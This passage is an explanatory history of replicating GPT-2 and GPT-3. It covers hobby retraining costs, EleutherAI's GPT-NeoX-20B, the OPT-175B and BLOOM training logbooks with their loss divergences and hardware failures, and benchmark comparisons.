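Training GPT-2 has since become a hobby project. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has helped bring the cost down. He estimates that the original run cost about $43,000, based on 32 TPUs running for a week at $8 an hour each. His sources are a Reddit thread and a Hugging Face page rather than OpenAI's accounts, but the figure is close to the Brown group's $50,000.

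| Date | Model | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| May 2024 | llm.c, 124 million weights | 90 minutes | $20 |
| July 2024 | llm.c, 1.5 billion weights | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat, slightly better than GPT-2 | 12 hours | about $290 |
| January 2026 | nanochat, slightly better than GPT-2 | 3 hours | $73 |

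Karpathy's llm.c is a program of about 4,000 lines that trains GPT-2's architecture. Its small model was trained on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, according to Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024). For the full-size run, Karpathy cautioned that he had not finished tuning the program and that his evaluations were not comprehensive, according to a summary of his post in Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024).

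Karpathy's next project, nanochat, trains a complete small chatbot. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) gives the 12-hour figure from its first release. By January 2026 Karpathy had cut the time to about three hours, and Apidog, a software company, reports a later record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly rate. The measure of success is CORE, a combined score on 22 tests. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and the January model scored 0.2585.

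The two rows for nanochat are not replications in Cottier's sense, because the architecture is no longer GPT-2's. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), Karpathy lists changes including a new way of encoding word order, a different optimizer and about 150 million extra weights that add almost no computation. He credits the 600-fold fall in cost to better chips, software, algorithms and data.

Most of this knowledge did not exist in 2019. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) studied a public contest to train a model that matches the smallest GPT-2 in the least time on eight Nvidia chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to techniques the contributors adapted and 1.6 to ones they invented. A $73 run in 2026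 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 was easy to copy when it came out. The prices also cover only one successful run each, not the experiments that led up to it.

### Equal loss, weaker model

A cheap retraining can match GPT-2 on one test and fall short on another. One hobbyist trained a 124-million-weight model for about $6 on a single rented graphics card. According to the model's description, *gpt2-124m-fineweb*, it has a lower loss than OpenAI's version on educational web pages, the kind of text it was trained on. The two models are level on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage. On LAMBADA, the hobbyist's model predicts the last word correctly 23% of the time, compared with 33% for OpenAI's model.

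Thomas met the same problem and tried to find its cause. By the spring of 2026 he could train a model "almost -- if not quite" as good as GPT-2 small in 44 hours on his own computer. His later models had a lower loss than OpenAI's. He then fine-tuned each model on instructions and answers, stopping when its error on held-out examples began to rise, and had GPT-5.5 score its answers to new questions out of 100. OpenAI's small model scored about 26 and the best of his own about 20, although his had the lower loss, 3.42 to 3.50.

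Thomas points out in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026) that his models should have had an advantage over OpenAI's small model. They had 163 million weights to its 124 million, and he measured loss on text from the same collection as their training text. He found a bug in his evaluation procedure, which was meant to restore the weights from before the error rose but never saved a separate copy of them. He fixed it and reran the whole test with more of the held-out examples. One of his models rose from eleventh place to third, which he thinks may be because it trained on the instructions for longer this time, or because he had set its dropout wrongly before. OpenAI's small model stayed second, behind OpenAI's medium model.

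Dropout was one possible explanation, but a model Thomas trained with it did worse than a similar one without it. Another possible explanation was the quality of OpenAI's training text. His models trained on educational pages had the worst loss but still scored around 17, better than most of the others, so the choice of text probably matters. He cannot test OpenAI's text directly because the company never published it.

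Thomas thought the most plausible explanation was that OpenAI had trained for much longer. He had used 3.2 billion tokens, so to test this he trained one new model on twice as much text and another on the same text twice. Both reached a loss of about 3.33, well below that of OpenAI's small model. Their instruction scores were 18.8 and 18.5, against 17.5 for the same design with normal training, but Thomas treats differences of a point or two as noise. A second round of marking put the two new models in the opposite order. He concluded that the experiment neither confirmed nor ruled out longer training as the explanation.

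A proper test would need to match the length of OpenAI's training run, which is unknown. Thomas estimates that OpenAI trained on about 10 billion tokens 42 times, for a total of 420 billion, while the hobbyist with the $6 model estimates a total of roughly 100 billion. Thomas's computer would take about seven months to train on 420 billion tokens.

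## EleutherAI's attempt to replicate GPT-3 with volunteers and shared code

When OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, Connor Leahy still had free use of Google's TPUs from his attempt to copy GPT-2. In July he, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open, according to EleutherAI's website. By February 2022 EleutherAI had released four language models, the largest of which was GPT-NeoX-20B.

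Anyone could join the group. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields outside machine learning. They worked unpaid and in public, so a stranger could read the discussion of a bug and suggest a fix. But volunteers often lost interest in a project, or delivered their part late or not at all.

### The Pile, GPT-Neo and GPT-J

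OpenAI had withheld GPT-3's training text, so the volunteers had to collect their own. They looked at typical pages from Common Crawl, found them poor and decided to add better sources. After months of work, they published the Pile on 1 January 2021. It holds 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including web pages, books, medical papers, patents, court opinions, program code, film subtitles and Enron emails. The volunteers did not try to copy GPT-3's training text, which came from web pages, books and Wikipedia. The Pile was also available to other developers, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs used it to train Jurassic-1, a model of about GPT-3's size.

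The group's first models, GPT-Neo, had 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. The volunteers trained them on the donated TPUs with Mesh TensorFlow, a Google library that splits a model across many chips. In a light-hearted history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) complains at length about the library's bugs and documentation. The group regarded both models as practice for something much larger and left them on a hard drive for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. It was surprised at how many people wanted them.

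GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion weights, followed in June 2021. Ben Wang and others trained it on spare TPUs with a new, simpler codebase, Mesh Transformer JAX. EleutherAI announced that the model performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, one of the smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper.

EleutherAI needed more hardware to train a model the size of GPT-3. The day after the Pile came out, it announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, which promised enough Nvidia chips to train a "GPT-3-scale" model. In return, the volunteers would thank CoreWeave publicly, try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. No money changed hands. By the summer of 2021, the volunteers had code that they believed could train a model with 175 billion weights or more, but a worldwide chip shortage had delayed the machines.

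### Filling the gaps in the GPT-3 paper

CoreWeave eventually supplied the project with twelve servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, for 96 chips in all. The volunteers used them to train a model with 20 billion weights. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes how they chose the model's design and settings. They could not practically try many settings at full size, so they took what they could from the GPT-3 paper and ran small experiments to choose some of the rest.

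- **Learning rate.** OpenAI had published rates for models with 13 billion and 175 billion weights but had not trained one with 20 billion. The group interpolated, taking a value between the two published ones.
- **Batch size.** The group used the same batch as the full-size GPT-3, about 3.15 million tokens, because large batches kept the chips busy.
- **Tokenizer.** GPT-3 used GPT-2's tokenizer. EleutherAI built a new one of the same size from the Pile, with single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, which are common in program code. One short Python function takes 39 tokens with it and 55 with GPT-2's.
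- **Word order.** GPT-3 learns a separate set of numbers for each position in the text. GPT-NeoX-20B uses rotary embeddings, a method other researchers published in 2021. It treats pairs of numbers in a token's internal representation as points on a plane and rotates them by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the network compares the tokens at positions *m* and *n*, the result then depends on the distance *m* − *n* and not on where the pair stands in the text. The group rotated only the first quarter of the numbers, which its experiments had shown to be a good compromise between speed and quality.
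- **Attention.** GPT-3 alternates between layers that compare every token with all earlier ones and layers that skip some comparisons. EleutherAI left out the second kind because it would have complicated the code.

EleutherAI built its training code largely on public software from two companies, Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Each copy of the model filled one server. The code divided the model's layers into four groups and split each group across two chips, the same two kinds of division OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The twelve servers trained their copies on different text and combined their corrections after every batch.

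Even with this software, the volunteers needed two weeks of trial and error to get the cluster running well, because they had never used its type of network connection. They also forgot to allow enough disk space to save intermediate copies of the model. According to a later history by EleutherAI, they planned to move the copies elsewhere by hand, but more than once they forgot to, and the run crashed.

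The group had meant to release the model at the end of 2021. When the run reached the end of the Pile, after roughly 300 billion tokens, the model was still improving, so the volunteers kept training on the same text until late January 2022. The paper's batch size and 150,000 training steps imply about 470 billion tokens in total, although the later history gives 400 billion. CoreWeave offered the model first through its own paid service, and the public could download the weights a week later, on 9 February.

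Black and colleagues doubted their training settings, which they had borrowed from a model with a different design, tokenizer and training text. They wrote that the values were almost certainly "no longer optimal, and potentially never were". In the first version of the paper, from February 2022, they suggested that the batch may have been too large for a model of this size, and the best learning rate depends partly on batch size. They also pointed to their weight decay, a setting that keeps weights from growing too large, which was a tenth of GPT-3's. They called much of the training of large models "effectively a folk art", known only to the staff of a few private companies.

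### What the code adds to the paper

EleutherAI's paper and its released code give different learning rates. The main text of the paper gives 0.97E-5, or 0.0000097, while the configuration file, *20B.yml*, has 0.97e-4, which is ten times as high. The file must be right, because the group said it had chosen a value between two of OpenAI's. OpenAI's lowest rate was 0.00006, for its largest model, so the figure in the text is too low.

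The mistake probably came from confusing the learning rate with the minimum rate, which the run reached at the end and which the configuration file lists as 0.97e-5. An appendix to the paper reproduces the configuration with the correct values, so a careful reader could have found the error without the code, but anyone who missed it would have trained at a tenth of the intended rate. EleutherAI's official page for the model still had the wrong number in August 2026.

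The second case concerns a mistake in the program itself. Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. GPT-3 runs one after the other. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B run both at once on the same input, which had made training about 15% faster in GPT-J's codebase. Before these steps comes a layer norm, an operation that rescales the numbers to keep them in a steady range. Black and colleagues meant both steps to share one layer norm:

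x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₁(x))

Their program gave each step its own:

x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₂(x))

By the time anyone noticed the mistake, the training run had gone too far to restart. Small experiments afterwards found no difference in performance, so it probably did no harm. But the architecture section of the February paper doesn't mention it, and anyone who rebuilt the network from that description would have got a slightly different one. Until EleutherAI added an explanation in April, only the code and the weights showed which network had actually been trained.

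Before GPT-J came out, Meta had released a larger model, Megatron-11B, with 11 billion weights, through its fairseq software collection. Black and colleagues could not get it to run because the code that came with it did not work. They had also heard that it was worse than GPT-J, and Phang and colleagues write that it "severely underperformed even much smaller models". Neither paper gives scores for it. Researchers generally left it out when they listed the largest public models.

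In the study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimated that having OpenAI's hyperparameters saved the GPT-NeoX-20B project about one month, with a 90% range of zero to three. He estimated that the lack of public training code added about two months (one to six), and that the lack of a ready-made dataset and the code to prepare one added about four weeks (one to ten). These are rough guesses, but the central estimates for missing code and data add up to only three of the 20 months between the GPT-3 paper and GPT-NeoX-20B's release.

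### How close the models came

To compare its models with others, EleutherAI wrote the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that runs many standard tests on different models in the same way. Like the Pile, it became a common tool for other developers. The volunteers had found that small differences in procedure could outweigh the differences between models. On one multiple-choice test, scoring a model by the probability it gave to the full text of the right answer, rather than to its letter, raised scores by about as much as going from 6.7 billion weights to 175 billion.

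The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompts contained no worked examples. Curie and DaVinci are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold access to. Their sizes are EleutherAI's estimates.

| Test | GPT-J-6B | GPT-3 Curie (6.7 billion) | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 DaVinci (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
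| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6 | 7.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |
| Average of 16 language tests | 45.0 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 51.9 |

GPT-J scored less than two points below Curie on average, and about two-thirds of that gap came from a single small test with a large margin of error. About a year after the GPT-3 paper, volunteers had roughly matched one of the smaller models in it. The tables of scores in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper do not include GPT-Neo. OpenAI sold no close counterpart to GPT-NeoX-20B, which beat Curie, a model with a third as many weights, and fell nearly four points short of DaVinci. The largest gap was in general knowledge. Both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were strong at arithmetic, which EleutherAI attributed to the many equations in the Pile. EleutherAI called the training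 data "almost certainly the biggest known unknown factor" in any comparison with GPT-3.

The public model closest in size to GPT-NeoX-20B was Meta's FairSeq 13B, which has 13 billion weights. GPT-NeoX-20B did better than FairSeq 13B on 22 of 32 evaluations, worse on four and about the same on six. Its worst result was on HellaSwag, where it scored 53.5% to FairSeq's 55.4%, a gap of four standard deviations. GPT-J had the same weakness against a FairSeq model of similar size. Black and colleagues first attributed the loss to the Pile's large share of text that isn't ordinary prose. But both GPT models beat their FairSeq counterparts on LAMBADA, which also tests how well models read prose, so they dropped that explanation and called the loss "largely inexplicable".

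EleutherAI's later history instead says that the group's first announcement understated the model's scores on both LAMBADA and HellaSwag because of a bug in the code that merged the model's separately stored pieces. The bug can't fully explain the HellaSwag gap, because the scores in the paper come from the unmerged model and still show it.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion weights

Cottier counts EleutherAI's project as a failed replication of GPT-3. Even a full-size version would not have qualified, because the group changed GPT-3's design. That classification does little to explain why the group fell short, but GPT-J's scores suggest that lack of skill was not the main obstacle.

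Hardware was a serious obstacle. GPT-NeoX-20B took about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP to train, or 18% of GPT-3's total, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. The run lasted 1,830 hours, about 76 days, on 96 chips. GPT-3's full training would have taken about 14 months on the same chips at the same efficiency. A company might have kept a cluster running for that long, but volunteers with day jobs and borrowed machines would have struggled to. DeepMind, Google and Meta were training larger models in the meantime.

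Black and colleagues argued that releasing the model would do little to speed up the leading laboratories, because the most important discovery was that larger models work better, and the implementation was "very fungible", meaning that many groups could produce one. That was true of companies with their own computing clusters, but EleutherAI still could not train a model of GPT-3's size, even though it had known about the discovery since it was founded and had working code by mid-2021.

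The group also lost people. Leahy left to start Conjecture, an AI safety company, while Gao and Wang joined OpenAI. EleutherAI's history attributes the departures partly to the difficulty of teaching volunteers skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. It describes the months after the release as a lull in which some members wondered whether EleutherAI was over.

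EleutherAI's members also stopped short of GPT-3's size partly by choice. They had wanted a large public model mainly to study it, and by the end of 2022 other groups had released models as large as GPT-3. They felt that "the torch had been passed" and turned to research on how models work internally. But they reached this view months after they had finished training their 20-billion-parameter model, so it better explains why they didn't try again than why their first attempt was so small. In January 2021 they had announced that they had the resources to train a GPT-3, but the model they had trained a year later was a ninth of that size.

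## What the OPT-175B and BLOOM training logbooks record

In 2022 two groups published detailed notes on training large language models, which EleutherAI's researchers had called a folk art. With OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, Meta released a 114-page logbook in which the engineers running the training had recorded faults, guesses and changes of plan as they happened. BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, published similar diaries of its final training run and of the failed tests before it. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Meta's model, is much briefer than the logbook and covers two months of trouble in three paragraphs and two graphs.

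In June 2022 Meta added logbooks for its smaller OPT models. Analytics India Magazine called the release of such extensive notes a first for the industry. BigScience had already released raw logs, however. Its *tr8-104B-logs* (2021) contains files uploaded in September 2021.

### Ten false starts

Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips for three months. They calculated that training on 300 billion tokens would take 33 days without interruptions, which left about two months to choose the settings. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) summarises a workshop talk in which Susan Zhang, one of the engineers, described how they spent that time.

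The team spent the first month on about ten false starts. It began with settings from another of its laboratory's models, tried a lower weight decay, moved towards GPT-3's published settings and changed the limit on the size of each update. It often went back to an earlier configuration. The engineers also found a bug in the code that split matrix multiplications between chips. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a chapter of a university course built around the logbook, counts some of the early tuning runs as wasted, because the bug might have made good settings look bad.

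Small test runs were more useful for choosing the training text. Susan Zhang and colleagues tried parts of the Pile, EleutherAI's text collection, on a model with 1.3 billion weights, and left out several that tended to make the corrections to the weights jump in size. But Zhang said that many of the difficulties at full size were hard to reproduce on a smaller scale, and a companion model with 66 billion weights turned out to be less stable than the one with 175 billion.

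Run 11 was the first attempt at the full training. The engineers started with their best guesses for the settings, then stopped and restarted the run several times. They tightened the limit on update size, switched the activation function from GeLU to ReLU, and changed how the model represents word order. The loss curves still looked bad, so they abandoned it and started run 12.

Zhang and colleagues write in their paper that their hyperparameters "largely follow" GPT-3's, but they list a peak learning rate of 0.00012 for the full-size model, twice OpenAI's value. That is also higher than the rates for their models with 13, 30 and 66 billion weights, although larger models usually get lower rates. They do not attribute the instability that followed to this choice, but their main fix was to lower the rate.

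### Broken machines

Many of the logbook's entries are about hardware. "Node down - requeue for 12.52a" means that a server had failed and the engineer on duty was putting the job back in the queue. The label "12.52a" appears to identify one of the many restarts of run 12. Another entry reports a "Node failure at ~1950 steps", and another gives the repair as "Replaced node-[1,39] in cloud UI", meaning the cloud provider's control panel. In a Hacker News discussion of the logbook, one reader pointed out an entry about the day the provider "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while adding spare machines.

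Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 replaced servers over two months. For each manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the servers to find the faulty one, removed it and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. Because there were far more replaced servers than manual restarts, they estimate that software restarted the job automatically at least 70 more times. The run used 992 of the team's 1,024 chips, which would have left four eight-chip servers as spares.

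### Loss divergences

The other recurring problem was divergence, in which the loss climbs and does not come back down. The engineers' main warning sign came from the number format. Meta kept the weights in FP16, a 16-bit format that cannot represent numbers above 65,504 and rounds very small ones to zero. Many of the corrections made to the weights during training are small enough to be rounded to zero.

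Dynamic loss scaling works around the problem by multiplying the loss by a large factor, which enlarges every correction equally. The program then divides the corrections by the same factor before it changes the weights. If a correction overflows, the program skips the update and reduces the factor. After a long enough stretch without overflows, it raises the factor again.

In Meta's run this factor sometimes crashed towards zero because corrections kept overflowing however far the program lowered it. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the crashes tended to coincide with divergence and with a jump in the size of the outputs of the network's last layer. They did not establish which caused which, but they used the pattern to choose where to restart. They looked for a checkpoint at which the factor was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's outputs would shrink instead of growing,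 then lowered the learning rate and resumed from there.

They also clipped the corrections harder. Clipping treats all the corrections in one update as a single vector *g* and shortens it if its length is greater than a limit *c*:

g ← g × min(1, c / ‖g‖)

Lowering *c* from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training made the run more stable. Other changes helped less. The engineers switched from the AdamW optimizer to SGD, a simpler one, but the model soon stopped improving, so they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor by hand helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. Moving to a newer version of Nvidia's Megatron software slowed the growth in the last layer and sped up training.

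According to Teague, the team had no formal procedure for testing such changes and mostly decided by arguing among themselves. Susan Zhang also acknowledged that it was an oversight not to use bfloat16, another 16-bit format that the A100 chips support and that is much less prone to overflow.

Bauer, Bode and colleagues, who study hardware errors in supercomputers, estimate that the run took 54 days, 18 of which were lost to errors. That leaves 36 days of useful work, close to the 33 that the team had planned. The calendar dates give a longer run, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. Including the month of false starts, Meta lost roughly seven to nine weeks to faults and missing know-how, out of the 23 months between the GPT-3 paper and the release of OPT-175B. So for a company with a large cluster, missing know-how of this kind explains only a small part of the lag. The loss would have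 mattered more to a poorer group. The engineers noted that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, which comes to about $1.1 million over 18 days.

### BigScience's failed tests

BigScience was having similar trouble in the same weeks. Before training BLOOM, it tried a model with 104 billion weights and could not keep it from diverging. The names of its log files include the time the program started. For experiment 12-e, they show two starts on 5 November 2021, the day Meta's run began, one each on 6 and 7 November, and two within four minutes on 12 November. Two of the gaps are close to 20 hours, which looks more like a time limit on the supercomputer than a crash. A reader would need notes written by a person to learn why nearly five days passed before the first start on 12 November, or what went wrong that morning.

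Stas Bekman, an engineer on the project, later turned his notes into a handbook. One of its chapters, Bekman and Foreman (2024), *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, identifies FP16 numbers and training text with "a lot of garbage in it" as the two main obstacles in the 104-billion-parameter tests. For BLOOM, BigScience switched to bfloat16, used much cleaner text and added a normalization step after the embedding.

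FP16 and bfloat16 both use one bit for the sign. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* explains that FP16 uses five bits for the exponent, which sets the range, and ten for the digits, while bfloat16 uses eight and seven. Bfloat16 therefore rounds more coarsely, but it has the range of an ordinary 32-bit number, up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Corrections rarely overflow or vanish in bfloat16, so training usually doesn't need loss scaling.

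BigScience put a layer norm, a rescaling step, directly after the embedding. The embedding is the table at the start of the network that turns each token into a list of numbers. The idea came from a public software library that contained a "stable" version of the embedding. A layer norm has its own weights, so a team has to add it before training starts and can't use it to rescue a run already under way.

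An even simpler setting had stopped the earliest tests. By default, Megatron drew the random starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. This was far too large for a model with 104 billion weights. Until BigScience worked that out, its runs could not get beyond the first few thousand steps, according to *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, another chapter of the handbook. The group found a better value with a formula from an earlier research paper, in which *h* is the width of the network:

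standard deviation = √(2 / 5h)

This gives 0.0059 for a width of 11,600. Zhang and colleagues used 0.006 for the OPT models, a value they copied from Nvidia's example script for training a GPT-3-sized model. That script came with the same software as the wrong default, so the right value was already public.

BigScience also tried many changes that helped less. Halving the learning rate to 0.00003 looked promising until the loss jumped around step 11,500 and took about 2,000 steps to recover. Changing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, usually only moved the problem to a different point in the run. The group also tried raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth.

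BLOOM's final training run began on 11 March 2022 on 384 A100 chips of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, with 32 more in reserve. BigScience (2022) expected it to take three to four months. The group was still uploading log files on 2 July, 113 days after the run began (BigScience, *tr11-176B-logs*, 2022). Anyone could follow the run on Twitter or in a log that BigScience updated hourly. The loss spiked once and recovered within 200 steps.

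Bekman and Foreman write that the three changes "made all the difference". But BigScience made them together, so the smooth final run can't show how much each one contributed. A later team that wanted the same result would have had to copy all three or run experiments to find out which it needed.

### Facts, procedures and judgments

Some entries in these logbooks contain know-how that would have fit in a line of a paper. Others amount to instructions a new engineer could follow. The rest are decisions people made without knowing whether they were right.

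| | Meta's OPT-175B | BigScience's models |
|---|---|---|
| Facts a paper could state | Training with SGD stalls; some parts of the Pile make the run unstable | The default spread of the starting weights is too large |
| Procedures | Test the servers, remove the faulty ones and resume from the last checkpoint | Go back to a checkpoint before the trouble and skip the text that came next |
| Judgments | When to give up on run 11; how far to lower the learning rate | Whether a spike will pass or ruin the run |

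Facts are the easiest kind of knowledge to pass on. BigScience's engineers had repeated training runs fail because the standard deviation of the initial weights was too high, and anyone can now enter a working value. But the OPT paper gives its value of 0.006 without indicating that 0.02 would have made training fail.

Teams can automate the procedures for handling failures. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B used about 16,000 newer chips and had 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Automatic systems handled 99% of them. The OPT-175B run had about 105 restarts on 992 chips over a similar period. If the two counts are comparable, the later run had about a quarter as many failures per chip, and people had to step in far less often.

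Judgments about loss spikes are harder to pass on. In BigScience's tests with a model of 13 billion weights, the loss spiked many times, sometimes hugely, and always recovered quickly. In one of the 104-billion-weight tests, it spiked, began to recover and then diverged. An engineer watching a spike begin can't tell whether the loss will recover, and waiting costs money. Bekman and Foreman warn that "understanding" such patterns mostly means recognising them, and that many of their own explanations are "educated guesses". Checking the text the model read just before a spike often doesn't explain it, because that text usually looks normal, the problem has often been building for many steps, and a single batch can be as long as a book.

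A team can still write a procedure for handling a problem it doesn't understand. Google saw dozens of loss spikes at irregular intervals while training PaLM and never found the root cause. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* describes how its engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, skipped the batches around the spike and continued training. Meta's rule for choosing a restart point likewise let engineers make part of the decision by checking a graph.

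Such rules can also go out of date. Meta's depends on the loss-scaling factor, which a team using bfloat16 normally doesn't have. Spikes still occur with bfloat16, however. PaLM had them on TPUs, the chips for which Google designed the format. At a 2025 conference, Huang, Zhu and colleagues still described spikes as a main source of instability, and a common remedy was to return to an earlier checkpoint, which loses training progress.

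### Who used the logbooks

Neither team published its record early enough to help the other much. Meta published its logbook in May 2022, when BLOOM had been training for almost two months. BigScience's test logs were public while Meta was training OPT-175B, but BigScience was still looking for the causes of its failures.

Some people carried experience directly from one project to another. The author list of *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) includes Stella Biderman, who had co-written EleutherAI's paper on GPT-NeoX-20B, and Aaron Gokaslan, who as a student had helped rebuild GPT-2. Bekman credits his own start more to practice than to reading, writing in the handbook's acknowledgements (reproduced by Ecosyste.ms) that he gained his initial know-how from the training runs others had trusted him with.

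The clearest use of the logbooks has been in teaching and research. The university course uses Meta's mistakes to explain why engineers should test their code before an expensive run and write down the reason for every change. Bauer and colleagues use the record of failures as data. Bekman's handbook, ML Engineering, lists public logbooks in *Resources* (2024) and recommends them as one of the best ways to learn about training instabilities and good hyperparameters.

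It is much harder to show that a logbook shortened anyone's replication. A team that avoided a failed run because it had read about someone else's would have no failure to report. The diary format also makes the useful parts hard to find. On Hacker News, nharada called Meta's logbook "the true secret sauce", but the reply was "Honestly, no" when another reader asked whether it had any particular highlights.

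### Training records since 2022

For some time, few developers published anything as detailed. Imbue, an American AI company, later described how it built the cluster for a model with 70 billion weights, starting from bare machines. A podcast episode about that work, *State of the Art*, suggested that it might be the first account this detailed since OPT-175B. Imbue covered matters that academic papers usually skip, such as the separate network it needed to set up hundreds of machines without visiting each one with a USB drive. It also released its set-up scripts, so other groups could run some of its procedures instead of reconstructing them from a description.

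Public run logs from OLMo, a family of fully open models, include the engineers' reasoning as well as the training curves. During one run the loss kept spiking and recovering, and the engineers let the run continue. In a note on *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, they explain that the model had always recovered. They now blame the spikes on an unlucky set of random starting weights. The note is more helpful to the next team than a graph of the spikes because it includes both the engineers' judgment and the outcome.

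Hugging Face's October 2025 guide to training its SmolLM3 model is closer to a textbook than a logbook. Its engineers wrote it after the run and arranged it by topic, so newcomers can look up a particular problem without reading months of entries. The engineers hit a bug in the code that splits work between chips, four years after Meta's team lost tuning runs to a similar one. Other teams could learn from Meta's logbook to test this code, but they would still have to find their own bugs. A guide written afterwards is weaker than a diary in one respect, because its writers already know which of their guesses were right.

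Other recent accounts describe far smoother runs. The summary of a talk on Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, reports "zero loss spikes" over 17 trillion tokens, more than 50 times as much text as OPT-175B was trained on. According to AI Council's *Trinity*, the talk also covers what broke when the team first tried Muon, a newer optimizer, at scale, and how the team recovered from faulty chips. In August 2026 Argonne National Laboratory (2026), an American government laboratory, taught a course session on pretraining, described as "lessons-learned, not a survey". The session drew on runs on the laboratory's own supercomputers, and its main topics included failures and automatic restarts.

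The log of a single run can't always show what caused a problem. The OLMo engineers, for example, could not tell from one run whether its starting weights caused the spikes. Testing this requires repeating the training with different random seeds, which is too expensive at the size of OPT-175B but feasible for small models. Researchers have since reproduced some large-model instabilities in small models. The developer honglu2875 has published *rig training logs*, complete records of 342 small runs, including a comparison of sudden jumps in the corrections across three seeds. According to the documentation, a seed alone does not identify a run, and the hardware is "part of a result".

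## How closely OPT-175B and BLOOM matched GPT-3

Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3's size and performance. BigScience wanted a multilingual model that performed about as well as other recent models, and BLOOM had almost the same number of weights as GPT-3. Both performed close to GPT-3 in English. OPT-175B scored slightly below GPT-3 on Meta's own tests but above it on Stanford University's, where BLOOM and GPT-3 scored roughly the same. The size of the gap depends heavily on how testers word the questions and score the answers.

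| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 175 billion | 175 billion | 176 billion |
| Tokens read in training | 300 billion | Probably about 300 billion, from a collection of 180 billion | 366 billion |
| Languages | Mostly English | Mostly English | 46 human languages and 13 programming languages |
| Text | Common Crawl, pages linked from Reddit, books, Wikipedia | News, books, stories, Reddit discussions, parts of the Pile | 498 datasets, with 38% of the text from Common Crawl |
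| Number format | 16-bit (half precision) | FP16 | bfloat16 |

Accounts differ on whether Meta trained OPT-175B on 180 billion or 300 billion tokens. In Meta's paper, Zhang and colleagues give 180 billion as the size of their text collection and 300 billion as the length of their learning-rate schedule, but they don't give the total used in training. Assuming six operations per weight per token, their chips would have needed about 15 days for 180 billion tokens and 25 days for 300 billion at the top speed they report. The run included about 36 days of useful work, so 300 billion is more likely. In that case, Meta trained the model on much of the text twice.

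BigScience's collection held about 341 billion tokens. During training, new research suggested that large models needed more training text than developers had been using, so BigScience added 25 billion tokens of repeated text. English made up about 30% of the collection by size. If the tokens were divided in the same proportion, BLOOM was trained on roughly 110 billion tokens of English, a little over a third of GPT-3's total.

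BigScience also chose not to copy GPT-3's design. Le Scao and colleagues write that they could have reproduced an existing architecture exactly, but preferred to test changes to designs known to work at large sizes. One change they adopted was ALiBi, which represents word order by reducing the network's attention to more distant tokens.

### Meta's own tests

Zhang and colleagues ran OPT-175B on 16 standard tasks, using OpenAI's prompts where they could, and compared the results with the scores in the GPT-3 paper. The table shows OPT-175B's results when the prompts contained no worked examples.

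| OPT-175B compared with GPT-3 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| About the same | HellaSwag, StoryCloze, PIQA, ARC Easy, OpenBookQA, Winograd, WinoGrande, COPA, RTE, ReCoRD |
| Worse | ARC Challenge (school science), MultiRC (questions about a paragraph) |
| Better | WiC (whether a word means the same thing in two sentences) |
| Erratic for both | CB, BoolQ, WSC |

The paper reports three weaker tasks but names only two, and the counts add up to 16 only if there were two. It also doesn't list the ten tasks in the first row, which are the remaining ones. CB has only 56 questions, so each correct answer adds 1.8 percentage points to a model's score.

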